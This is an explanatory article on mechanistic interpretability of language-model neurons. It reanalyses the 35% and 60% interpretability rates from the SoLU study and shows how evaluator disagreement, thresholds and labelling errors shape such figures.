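# Do neurons labelled uninterpretable in language models stay uninterpretable on longer study?

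## Neurons, activations and what it means to call a neuron interpretable

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process tokens through a stack of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the numbers inside such a network to work out how it arrives at its predictions. Often they start with a neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer. They collect the texts on which it responds most strongly, called its top dataset examples, and look for a clear common theme. They label the neuron "interpretable" if they find one and "uninterpretable" if they don't.

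In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic spent a minute or two on each neuron and judged about 35% interpretable in ordinary models and about 60% in models with a modified design. These figures depend both on what a neuron computes and on what the person judging it gets to see, so they are not a simple count of the neurons that people can and cannot understand.

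### What a neuron computes

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's list separately. The neurons are in the MLP blocks, which together hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that recurs in this literature, has 14,336 neurons in each layer.

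A neuron has an input vector $w_{in}$ and an output vector $w_{out}$, both as long as the residual stream $r$. It multiplies $w_{in}$ and $r$ entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a single number, $w_{in} \cdot r$. An activation function, Act, turns that number into the neuron's activation. The activation then scales $w_{out}$:

$$\text{output} = w_{out} \times \text{Act}(w_{in} \cdot r)$$

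The block adds up the outputs of all its neurons and writes the sum back into the residual stream. (Many designs also have constant terms, which make no difference here.)

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers (a real one has thousands), and let $r = (2, 1, -1)$, $w_{in} = (1, 0.5, -1)$ and $w_{out} = (0, 2, -1)$. The weighted sum is $2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5$. If the activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, the activation is also 3.5. The neuron then adds $(0, 7, -3.5)$ to the stream, which becomes $(2, 8, -4.5)$. At another token, with $r = (-1, 1, 2)$, the weighted sum is $-2.5$, so the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing. In short, $w_{in}$ determines where the neuron is active, and $w_{out}$ determines what it adds to the stream when it is. Most interpretability labels are based only on where the neuron is active.

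Current open models mostly use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, each with its own input vector. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) writes the activation as $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Since $u$ can be negative, a strong activation can be either a large positive or a large negative value. Each sign corresponds to its own direction in the residual stream, roughly the sum or the difference of the two input vectors, so the paper counts every gated neuron as two features. An evaluator who looks only at the largest positive activations sees only one of these features.

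### Why neurons are natural units, and why they may be the wrong ones

Most of the vectors in a transformer have no preferred axes. If only linear operations surround a vector, one can rotate it and undo the rotation in the next operation without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect the individual coordinates to mean anything. The hidden layer of an MLP block does have preferred axes, because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. But if one first rotates $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, it becomes about $(1.4, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$, so the result depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Having one makes it plausible, though not certain, that the model's features line up with single neurons.

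Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, may have found a practical sign of this. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of components that accounts for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the components were neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP block's output, which do not pass through an elementwise function. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

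Many neurons, however, respond to inputs that seem unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one describable property of the input.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. A layer of $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and the overlaps cause little interference if the features rarely occur together. For example, two neurons could represent three features, with A producing the activations (1, 0), B producing (0, 1) and C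 producing (0.7, 0.7). As long as A and B never occur at the same token, later layers can distinguish all three. But the first neuron fires on both A and C, so anyone who inspects it alone sees two unrelated themes.

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one explanation for it. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the two are distinct and describes other ways a neuron can come to look polysemantic. A network can compute the product $xy$ as $(x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$, in which case some neurons track $x+y$ and others $x-y$. Someone who thinks in terms of $x$ and $y$ will see these neurons as mixed, even though the problem has only two dimensions and doesn't require superposition. A commenter on the essay adds that the inspector may simply lack the concept a neuron tracks. Someone who knows little thermodynamics would see an entropy-tracking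 unit's activation rise with heat and also when two gases mix, and would conclude that the unit was polysemantic. The essay doesn't demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author expects superposition to cause a substantial part of what people observe.

Bricken and colleagues also argue that the training objective can favour neurons that respond to several features, even without superposition. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, each followed by its own next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise gives the other three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. When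 they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

The causes matter because longer study has different results for each. The entropy unit becomes interpretable once someone with the right background looks at it, and the $x+y$ neuron once someone tries the right combination. No amount of study will find a single theme in the neuron that fires on A and C, but a list of two themes would describe it completely.

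Low rates of interpretable neurons helped to push the field towards other units of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It approximates the vector $x$ of a layer's activations as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at any token. In their main run Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. A transcoder also uses a few active features at a time, but it predicts the MLP block's output from the block's input, and so can stand in for the block's computation. Both are approximations that leave some error. They are also less of a departure from neurons than one might expect: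 across 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features closely matching a single neuron account for around half of the active features in late layers.

### The four parts of a label

Whether a neuron is labelled interpretable depends on the evidence the judge sees, the form of explanation that counts, the threshold for success and the effort spent. Elhage and colleagues typically gave the evaluator 20 text snippets containing tokens on which the neuron fired heavily. The evaluator had one to two minutes to find a single rule or category, such as a particular word or any phrase about music, that covered at least 80% of the strongest firings.

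Elhage and colleagues point out that their evaluators saw no counterexamples, except by chance within the same snippet. A neuron that fires on a third of all phrases about music would have looked the same to them as one that fires on every such phrase. Bricken and colleagues later divided the range between zero and a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew texts from each. A neuron whose weaker activations are unrelated to its strongest ones can be judged interpretable from the 20 snippets but not from this broader sample.

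Whether a neuron counts as interpretable depends just as much on the form of explanation allowed. A neuron that fires on Korean text and on HTTP requests fails if the judge may write only one rule, but passes if the judge may write two. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, built a method that assigns several concepts to a unit instead of one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) took up the same problem in *NeuronScope*, arguing that explanations written in a single pass struggle with neurons that respond to several concepts. If several rules are allowed, their number must still be limited, because a long enough list will fit any neuron.

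The threshold is the simplest case. If one rule covers 15 of 20 snippets, the neuron fails at 80% and passes at 70%.

Elhage and colleagues expected their short inspections to produce both false positives (plausible explanations that closer study would refute) and false negatives (simple, correct explanations that nobody found in time). They contrast this with earlier work on a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model, which took two papers and seven lines of evidence.

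All four parts can change while the neuron's weights stay the same. So when a second study reverses a label, the original label was not necessarily wrong, because the two studies may have addressed different questions.

### Three claims behind one word

Much of the confusion arises because people call a neuron "interpretable" based on different kinds of evidence, which can be a pattern in its strongest activations, a pattern across all its activations, or a known role in the model's computation.

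A label can be right about a neuron's strongest activations and wrong about its activations as a whole. Suppose that over a million tokens a neuron is active on 10,000. On 200 of these the activation is high, 8 on average, and 190 of the 200 are names of musical instruments. On the other 9,800 the activation averages 1, and the tokens are dates in contracts, surnames and closing brackets, with no instruments among them. A judge who sees the top 20 examples finds violins and oboes and labels the neuron interpretable within seconds. That label is correct for the strongest activations but badly wrong for the full set, since only about 2% of the tokens that activate the neuron are instruments. It is still wrong if tokens are weighted by activation, because the strong activations add up to 1,600 and the weak ones to 9,800, which puts about 86% of the total in the weak range that the judge never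 saw.

Bricken and colleagues argue that it matters most to interpret large activations correctly, because they have larger effects on a model's predictions. This holds for any single token, but across many tokens weak activations can be numerous enough to make up for their size, as they are in the invented case.

Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the quick test, write in a note added after publication that they have become more pessimistic about it, because top examples show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly. Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. Their test scores a unit by how easily its activating texts can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons scored about as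 well as transcoder features on top activations, but their scores fell noticeably further when the texts came from the whole range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the broader activations as several coherent clusters, which suggests that a list of themes might describe a neuron that no single rule fits.

Knowing what a neuron fires on does not establish its role. A neuron that fired only on instruments might still write to the residual stream in a direction that no later layer uses, so someone also has to examine its output side. In a one-layer model this is fairly direct, because $w_{out}$ translates almost linearly into higher or lower scores for each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in such a model that fires on base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of letters and digits, and confirmed from its output weights that it makes random mixed-case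 strings more likely and common English words less likely.

In deeper models, later layers transform whatever a neuron writes, so researchers use ablation, setting activations to zero and recording how the prediction changes. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, used it to test six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random ones usually changed almost nothing. When they kept the six, plus four neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the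 median was only 0.053.

That is much stronger evidence of a role than any set of top examples could supply, but it is evidence about the six neurons as a group. With the other neurons in those layers already removed, removing any one of the six barely changed the prediction, because the remaining five compensated. A researcher who ablated these neurons one at a time could have concluded that none of them mattered. The experiment also doesn't establish what each of the six responds to in texts without an "an", so we can know that a neuron contributes to a computation without knowing the pattern across all its activations.

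## The quick-inspection experiment behind the 35% and 60% figures

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a new activation function, SoLU (softmax linear unit), makes neurons easier to interpret. SoLU lets a strongly active neuron suppress the others in its layer, which they hoped would lead the model to give each feature its own neuron. To test this, they compared the share of neurons that looked interpretable in ordinary models with the share in SoLU models. The 35% figure is the baseline for that comparison, and they did not set out to survey what ordinary language models contain.

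The comparison is fair only if the two kinds of model are about equally good at predicting text. SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations, removed this drop in performance, and each SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. But the SoLU models now differed from the ordinary ones in both SoLU and the extra LayerNorm, so either could cause a difference in readability.

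### What the evaluators did

Elhage and colleagues used ordinary and SoLU versions of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. They took 60 random neurons from each of the ten models. To separate the effect of SoLU from that of the extra LayerNorm, they also trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU and took 60 neurons from it, for a total of 660.

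As described earlier, the evaluators passed a neuron if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest firings. Each text snippet was a few paragraphs long, with shades of red showing where and how strongly the neuron fired. At one to two minutes per neuron, one pass through all 660 takes 11 to 22 hours.

Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, judged the neurons. Because they had an interest in the result, they saw the neurons in random order and were not told which model each one came from. This kept them from knowingly favouring SoLU, unless they could recognise its neurons by sight. SoLU shrinks weak activations, so its snippets presumably had fewer faint highlights, and an evaluator might have started to guess the model after judging a few dozen neurons.

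### The rates and how uncertain they are

In the models with up to 40 layers, the evaluators labelled about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers, the rates were 33% and 42%. The rate for the 16-layer control was about halfway between those of its ordinary and SoLU counterparts.

With samples this small, chance matters. The standard error of a gap between two rates is the typical amount by which the luck of the draw moves it:

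$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of neurons behind them. For the 64-layer models this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{60} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{60}} \approx 0.088$$

or about 9 points, as large as the gap itself. In whole neurons, 33% and 42% of 60 are 20 and 25, so the entire difference at 64 layers comes down to five neurons. The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from 8 points in favour of the ordinary model to 26 points in favour of SoLU. These data are therefore compatible with SoLU having no effect at this size, and just about compatible with the full effect seen in smaller models.

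| Models | Neurons per design | Ordinary | SoLU | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers, pooled | 240 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 4.4 |
| A single one of these sizes | 60 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 8.8 |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 9 | 8.8 |

The pooled gap for the smaller models is more than five standard errors from zero, so chance in the choice of neurons can't plausibly explain it.

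Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition at around 50 billion parameters, where most of SoLU's benefit disappears. The evidence for this transition is weaker than the evidence for the benefit itself. SoLU's advantage shrank by 16 points, with a standard error of about 10. The fall in the SoLU rate alone, from 60% to 42%, is more convincing, at about two and a half standard errors. Something probably changed in the largest SoLU model, but the experiment included only one model of that size.

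The control result is even harder to interpret. A rate halfway between 35% and 60% is about 12 points from each, and the standard error of either difference is about 9 points. The paper's suggestion that LayerNorm alone may provide some but not all of the benefit is a reasonable best guess, but sixty neurons are too few to rule out that it provides nearly all of the benefit or nearly none.

All these standard errors cover only the uncertainty from the choice of neurons. They don't include how much the rate would vary if the same model were retrained, although the agreement between four model sizes makes it somewhat less likely that the result comes from one unusual model. They also don't include uncertainty from the evaluators, and there is direct evidence of a problem there.

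### One evaluator in three saw a different baseline

One of the three evaluators labelled about 20% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, and the other two labelled about 40%. All three labelled about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. The three rates for ordinary neurons average 33%, so the reported figure of "about 35%" seems to combine two different standards for calling a neuron interpretable.

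The paper doesn't specify whether the three evaluators judged the same neurons. If they did, sampling explains none of their disagreement. If each judged a separate third, each would have judged about 100 ordinary neurons across the five sizes, and a 20-point difference between the strict evaluator and the other two would be almost four standard errors. Either way, the evaluators very likely disagreed because they judged neurons differently.

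After unblinding the data, the evaluators discussed the difference and felt that the one with the lower rate had a higher bar and, in particular, was less willing to ignore small activations. That reluctance fits the numbers better than a generally higher bar, which should have lowered the SoLU rate too, and didn't. It would mostly count against ordinary neurons if, as seems likely, the SoLU snippets had few small activations. Nobody tested this, and Elhage and colleagues hesitate to conclude that a stricter definition would show a larger effect.

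The disagreement between evaluators doesn't much affect the comparison between designs, because every evaluator favoured SoLU, by 20 or 40 points. It matters much more for the baseline figure, which moved by 20 points with a change of evaluator, while its sampling error over 240 neurons is about 3 points. A study of another ordinary model could report 20% or 40% without contradicting the 2022 result. If the evaluators saw the same neurons, or similar samples, then roughly one ordinary neuron in five was interpretable to one careful person and uninterpretable to another, with the same instructions and the same two minutes.

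### What the authors expected from longer study

Elhage and colleagues expected the quick labels to contain errors in both directions, but used them because they thought a quick label was probably correlated with the result of a longer investigation. They also thought ease of interpretation was valuable in itself, because researchers can only hope to reverse-engineer large groups of neurons if most of them take little effort to interpret.

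The first reason is an empirical claim that the experiment didn't test. Testing it would have required studying a sample of the 660 neurons at length and comparing the results with the quick labels. The paper includes no such comparison, so it gives no error rate for either label.

The SoLU paper does include some longer, unsystematic study of neurons. It describes a neuron that fires on numbers only when they count people, and three neurons that fire on the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. The authors examined these more closely than in the two-minute test, but they call the work superficial compared with the studies of curve detectors in vision models and are not highly confident in most of their theories. They also chose the examples because they were interesting, so these neurons can't indicate what share of a random sample would survive longer study.

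The researchers suggested that longer study might make sense of some neurons, but their experience with ordinary models is a reason to think more time may not be enough. Before SoLU, they made almost no progress on neurons in early layers, "despite significant effort". Once they had SoLU models, they easily understood many early-layer neurons. This evidence is anecdotal, and a failed search doesn't prove that there was nothing to find.

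### The hypothesis about the largest model

The suggestion that more time would help is most concrete for the 64-layer SoLU model, which had a rate of 42%. Elhage and colleagues did not know why it did worse than the smaller models. One theory was that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator is less likely to recognise in a minute or two. If so, the neurons would still be interpretable, but not easily. The 64-layer model's neurons did seem to the researchers to represent more sophisticated concepts. The other theory was that something about very deep models, or how they train, weakens the effect of SoLU.

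The ordinary models are weak evidence against the first theory. If concepts become too sophisticated for a two-minute test, we would expect the ordinary 64-layer model's rate to fall too, but it hardly moved, from about 35% to 33%. The SoLU rate fell by three tenths. The same proportional fall would have taken the ordinary rate to about 25%, and with 60 neurons, the observed 33% is only about one and a half standard errors above that. The ordinary rate may also have held steady because the neurons that pass the test are mostly simple ones, which stay simple as models grow.

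Automated work provides some indirect evidence. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise an OpenAI project in which one language model wrote short explanations of another model's neurons and a third used those explanations to predict the neurons' activations. The explanations' scores fell steeply as the model under study grew. This could be because neurons in larger models have subtler meanings, or because fewer of them have a single meaning at all.

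A direct test would be to study the rejected neurons for longer. At 64 layers, the evaluators rejected 35 of the 60 SoLU neurons. If 11 of these turned out to have a single correct explanation, the rate would rise from 42% to 60%. That alone wouldn't confirm the theory, because longer study would probably also find explanations for some rejected neurons in the smaller models. If the theory is right, it should do so for a larger share of the rejected neurons at 64 layers than at 16 or 24. If the shares were similar, a weaker effect of SoLU in deep models would better explain the 42% rate.

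Such a test needs a guard against false explanations, since a person who studies 20 snippets for an hour will often find some rule that fits them. Evaluators would have to write down their rule and then use it to predict where the neuron fires in new texts, including texts that match the rule but might not activate the neuron. It would also help to mix in fake neurons, made by moving the highlights to random tokens, to measure how often people find a rule after an hour when there is no real pattern.

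No one appears to have published a test like this on the 64-layer models. The general idea is credible enough. Bricken and colleagues mention features learned by their sparse autoencoders that made no sense to them at first but that they understood after a deeper look. However, they had built those features to be more readable than neurons, and they don't report how often this happened.

### Why the authors lost confidence in the measure

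Elhage and colleagues later added a pessimistic note to the paper. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would tend to have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them less optimistic, "at least once one begins trying to optimize for large activations to be monosemantic". They had invented the measure to guide experiments on architecture that aim at monosemantic models, and they now consider it a poor guide for that purpose.

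The condition about optimizing matters because it affects the two figures differently. SoLU rewards a layer for having a few large activations, which are what the quick test examines. Such a design can raise the score by making a neuron's strong activations easier to interpret while the rest of its behaviour stays as mixed as before. In the original paper, the authors had already found signs that unrelated features survive in the weak activations of SoLU models. Nobody had optimized the ordinary models for interpretable strong activations, so in those models strong activations may be a better guide to a neuron's general behaviour, though the note doesn't specify how good a guide they are.

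It doesn't identify the further experiments either, but Bricken and colleagues, an overlapping team at the same company, describe work that fits the description, including the models in which only one neuron is active at a time. They concluded from these attempts that changing the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic, and they turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

The caveat mainly affects the neurons that passed. Some of these may be mixtures at weaker activations, so 35% and 60% are more likely to overstate than to understate the share of neurons with a single meaning at all activation levels. The caveat changes little for the 65% of ordinary neurons that failed. No single rule was apparent from their strongest activations within two minutes, and it is still unknown, as it was in 2022, whether one would have been apparent within an hour. The authors still consider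 tidy top examples useful as a hint that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than its others and may be worth a closer look.

### The replication that nobody seems to have published

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, later included a replication in his public list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Problem 9.51 is to compare SoLU models with models that use GELU, a common activation function, by looking for consistent patterns in top examples, and to find out whether SoLU still does better and what the actual rates are. Problem 9.52 is to find a better and more robust measure, and to see how far reasonable measures agree. A community copy of the chapter, *Learned Features in Language Models*, lists these problems as 9.52 and 9.53.

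The question was worth asking because Elhage and colleagues had studied one family of models trained on one dataset, and they could not rule out that other details of their architecture contributed to the result. Nanda had also released small GELU and SoLU models that started from identical weights and were trained on the same data in the same order, as well as a website with the top 20 texts for every neuron in a range of models. With these, it looked as if one person could inspect 60 neurons from each of two models in two to four hours.

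Even so, no published answer with rates for both kinds of model has turned up. Several projects studied related questions. At a hackathon, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) worked on a related problem from the list, in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They looked in a one-layer model for signs that LayerNorm restores features that SoLU had suppressed. They found no compelling evidence and did not label any neurons. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compares small GELU and SoLU models by stitching, or connecting part of one model to part of another and measuring how much worse the combination predicts text. Stitching a GELU model to a SoLU model worsened predictions more than stitching two GELU models together. This is evidence that the two kinds of model represent text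 differently inside, but it doesn't show which is easier for a person to interpret. Nanda later replicated the sparse autoencoder work in *Open Source Replication and Commentary*, but not the SoLU comparison.

The closest thing to independent support comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which reports that training models with different activation functions improved the scores of automated explanations. This agrees with the broad claim that the activation function affects how easy neurons are to explain. It is not a second estimate of the 35% or the 60%, because the measure was an automated score rather than a person's yes-or-no judgment.

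Other researchers have since built on the result, sometimes in stronger terms than the experiment supports. In 2022 the evaluators recorded only that more SoLU neurons had strong activations with an evident common theme. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tests its method for turning a neuron's behaviour into a graph on a SoLU model with 18,432 neurons, and gives as its reason that such models have more neurons that represent a single feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also says that SoLU models have more of these monosemantic neurons, but adds that the weaker activations remain polysemantic.

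Researchers may have lost interest in repeating the comparison as the SoLU design fell out of use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, calls SoLU transformers uncommon and counts this as a limitation of methods that depend on them. The 60% figure therefore describes a kind of model that few people use. The 35% figure is more widely relevant because it concerns ordinary models, but it comes from at most 300 neurons in one company's models. The three people who judged them disagreed about the threshold for calling a neuron interpretable.

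## How thresholds and labelling errors change the reported share

Evaluators in 2022 differed by 20 points on ordinary neurons, which can happen without anyone being careless. The reported share depends on the threshold, how often the judge errs in each direction, which neurons are examined again, and how complicated an explanation is allowed to be. Changing any of these can move the share by several points even when the model is unchanged.

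### Where the bar is

Suppose the rule "phrases about music" fits 75% of a neuron's strong firings. Under the 80% rule this neuron should fail. But an evaluator sees only 20 snippets, and passes the neuron if the rule fits at least 16 of them. If each snippet is an independent draw from the strong firings, the probability of a pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.75^k\, 0.25^{20-k} \approx 0.415$$

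Two evaluators with separate draws agree if both pass the neuron or both fail it, which has probability $0.415^2 + 0.585^2 \approx 0.51$. That is about the agreement expected from coin tosses, even though both apply the rule perfectly. A neuron with a true fit of 85% should pass, but it fails on about 17% of draws.

The 20 strongest snippets for a given corpus are fixed, not drawn at random. The calculation therefore models what happens when the corpus changes, or when researchers sample from the strong firings instead of taking the top 20. It also assumes that the evaluator has a rule in mind before reading the snippets. Someone who chooses a rule afterwards will tend to choose one that happens to fit them, which makes passing easier.

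Using more snippets reduces labelling errors. With 100 snippets and a threshold of 80, the 75% neuron passes only about 15% of the time, and two evaluators agree on whether it passes about three times in four.

Changing the threshold has a larger effect. The table shows how likely a neuron is to pass at each of three thresholds, for four values of the true fit. The last row gives the share of neurons that would pass in a hypothetical model where a quarter of the neurons have each value.

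| True fit of the best rule | Bar at 14 of 20 | Bar at 16 of 20 | Bar at 18 of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 85% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Share passing | 80% | 59% | 36% |

Raising the threshold from 16 to 18 snippets lowers the reported share by 23 points, almost as much as the 25-point difference between SoLU models and ordinary ones. Rates from studies with different thresholds therefore can't be compared directly, whether the threshold is a number of snippets or an automated score.

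Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, show how much the choice of cut-off can change a reported share, although their cut-off applies to a neuron's effect on the output and not to its interpretability. They measured how strongly each neuron directly pushes the scores of possible next tokens in three copies of a 405-million-parameter model, each trained from a different random start. At a cut-off of 0.25 on their scale, 10.6% of the 294,912 neurons counted as having a material push. The share was 16.8% at 0.20 and 7.0% at 0.30. The three copies differed from these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points, so retraining the model changed the share far less than moving the cut-off by 0.05.

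### What an observed 35% could mean

Now suppose that long study could settle whether each neuron is interpretable, and let $p$ be the true share. The quick test wrongly rejects a fraction $g$ of the interpretable neurons and wrongly passes a fraction $f$ of the others. The share it reports is then

$$s = p(1-g) + (1-p)f$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{s - f}{1 - g - f}$$

With $f = 0.10$ and $g = 0.30$, an observed 35% corresponds to a true share of $0.25/0.60 \approx 42\%$. With $f = 0.25$ and $g = 0.10$, it corresponds to $0.10/0.65 \approx 15\%$. These error rates are illustrative. Elhage and colleagues expected both kinds of error but estimated neither, so their data can't show whether 42% or 15% is closer to the true share. If the quick test is better than chance, an observed 35% implies that $f$ is at most 0.35 and $g$ at most 0.65, but even with these limits,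 $p$ could take almost any value.

Closer study would give very different results in the two cases, even though 35 neurons in a sample of 100 pass in both. In the first case, about 6 of those 35 pass by mistake, and the evaluator missed an explanation for about 12 of the 65 rejected neurons. In the second case, about 21 of the 35 pass by mistake, and the evaluator missed an explanation for only one or two of the rejected neurons.

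Errors also shrink the observed differences between models. If the same $f$ and $g$ apply to two designs, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by $1 - g - f$. In the first case, the observed 35% and 60% correspond to true shares of 42% and 83%, so the true gap would be about 42 points. This correction fails if the designs have different error rates. SoLU's may well differ, because it tidies up the activations that the quick test examines.

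Labelling errors can fall mostly in one direction. For *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), five graduate students checked a language model's descriptions of 272 attention heads, the parts that make up attention blocks. The model was right about whether a head's data contained a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of the failures, it had described a pattern that wasn't visible in the data. That makes about 17 false positives and 3 false negatives per 100 heads, so the model overstated the share of heads with a pattern by about 14 or 15 percentage points. People judging neurons may err differently, but estimating how much their errors change the reported share requires knowing the direction of the errors as well as the rate.

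### Giving only the failures a second look

Suppose 35 of 100 neurons pass the quick test. A researcher then studies the other 65 for longer and finds an explanation for 20% of them, or 13 neurons, which raises the interpretable share from 35% to 48%. If the researcher also restudies the original 35 and 20% of those fail, the count drops by 7 and the share is 41%.

Re-examining only the neurons labelled uninterpretable can raise the reported share of interpretable neurons but cannot lower it, and re-examining only those labelled interpretable has the opposite effect. This holds even if the labels contain no information. For example, if a judge passes 35% of neurons at random, 65 of every 100 fail. When the judge re-examines those 65, about 23 pass, and the share rises to 58%. If the judge also re-examined the 35 that first passed, about 23 would fail, and the share would return to 35%.

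The rescues may still be genuine, and a correct explanation for even one rejected neuron is a real result. But adding the rescues to the original passes doesn't give a valid new estimate of the share. That requires restudying a random sample of both the passed and the rejected neurons by the same method, ideally without knowing the first label. With 30 neurons from each group and the rates above, the standard error of the 41% from this restudy is about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 41% from 15% but not from 48%.

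### Explanation length as a hidden threshold

The 2022 instructions specified "a single rule or category", which leaves open what counts as single. "Music or harbours" looks like two categories, but an evaluator could count it as one by describing it as "things in a seaside town". An evaluator who does so applies a looser standard, even if the 80% threshold stays the same.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, defined the complexity of an explanation and varied it. They studied 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier that recognises kinds of scene. Their images had pixel-level annotations for 1,105 concepts, such as objects, parts and colours. They counted a unit as active at the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest, and searched for the formula that best matched those positions. A formula joins concepts with AND, OR and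 NOT, and its length is the number of concepts in it.

They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{positions where the unit is active and the formula holds}}{\text{positions where the unit is active or the formula holds}}$$

If a unit is active at 100 positions, a formula holds at 200 and they overlap at 50, the union is 250 and the IoU is 0.2. Unlike the 80% rule, IoU falls with each position where the formula holds but the unit is silent. A formula that covers 80 of a unit's 100 active positions but holds at 1,000 positions in all would pass the 80% rule with an IoU of only $80/1{,}020 \approx 0.08$.

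The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, a rise of 68%. The best single concept for one unit was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula raised this to 0.12, and a ten-concept formula raised it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. The unit apparently responds to sports grounds in general, so the longer formula corrected a misleading label.

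The score was bound to rise or stay level, however, because a limit of ten concepts still permits every shorter formula. Mu and Andreas also found that only 42% of the one-concept explanations belonged to a single unit, against 97% at length three and 100% at length ten. They take this as evidence that units are specialised, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are more than a billion ways to pick three concepts in order from 1,105, so even units that do nearly the same thing would usually end up with different formulas.

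They then inspected 128 units by hand along with their length-ten formulas, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Yet the formulas fit the units poorly. The mean IoU was 0.099, so at most one unit in eight could have reached 0.8, however the scores were distributed. A unit counted as meaningful if a person judged it so with the help of its formula, regardless of its score.

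The fit can also be good when the explanation is useless. Mu and Andreas applied the same method to a text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They label its neuron 473 "unclear", although its formula had an IoU of 0.586, far above the 0.123 of a neuron they describe as sensitive to gender. The formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second to lack three particular words, which must be true of most sentence pairs. If a neuron is active on 59% of inputs, a rule that matches every input has an IoU of 0.59.

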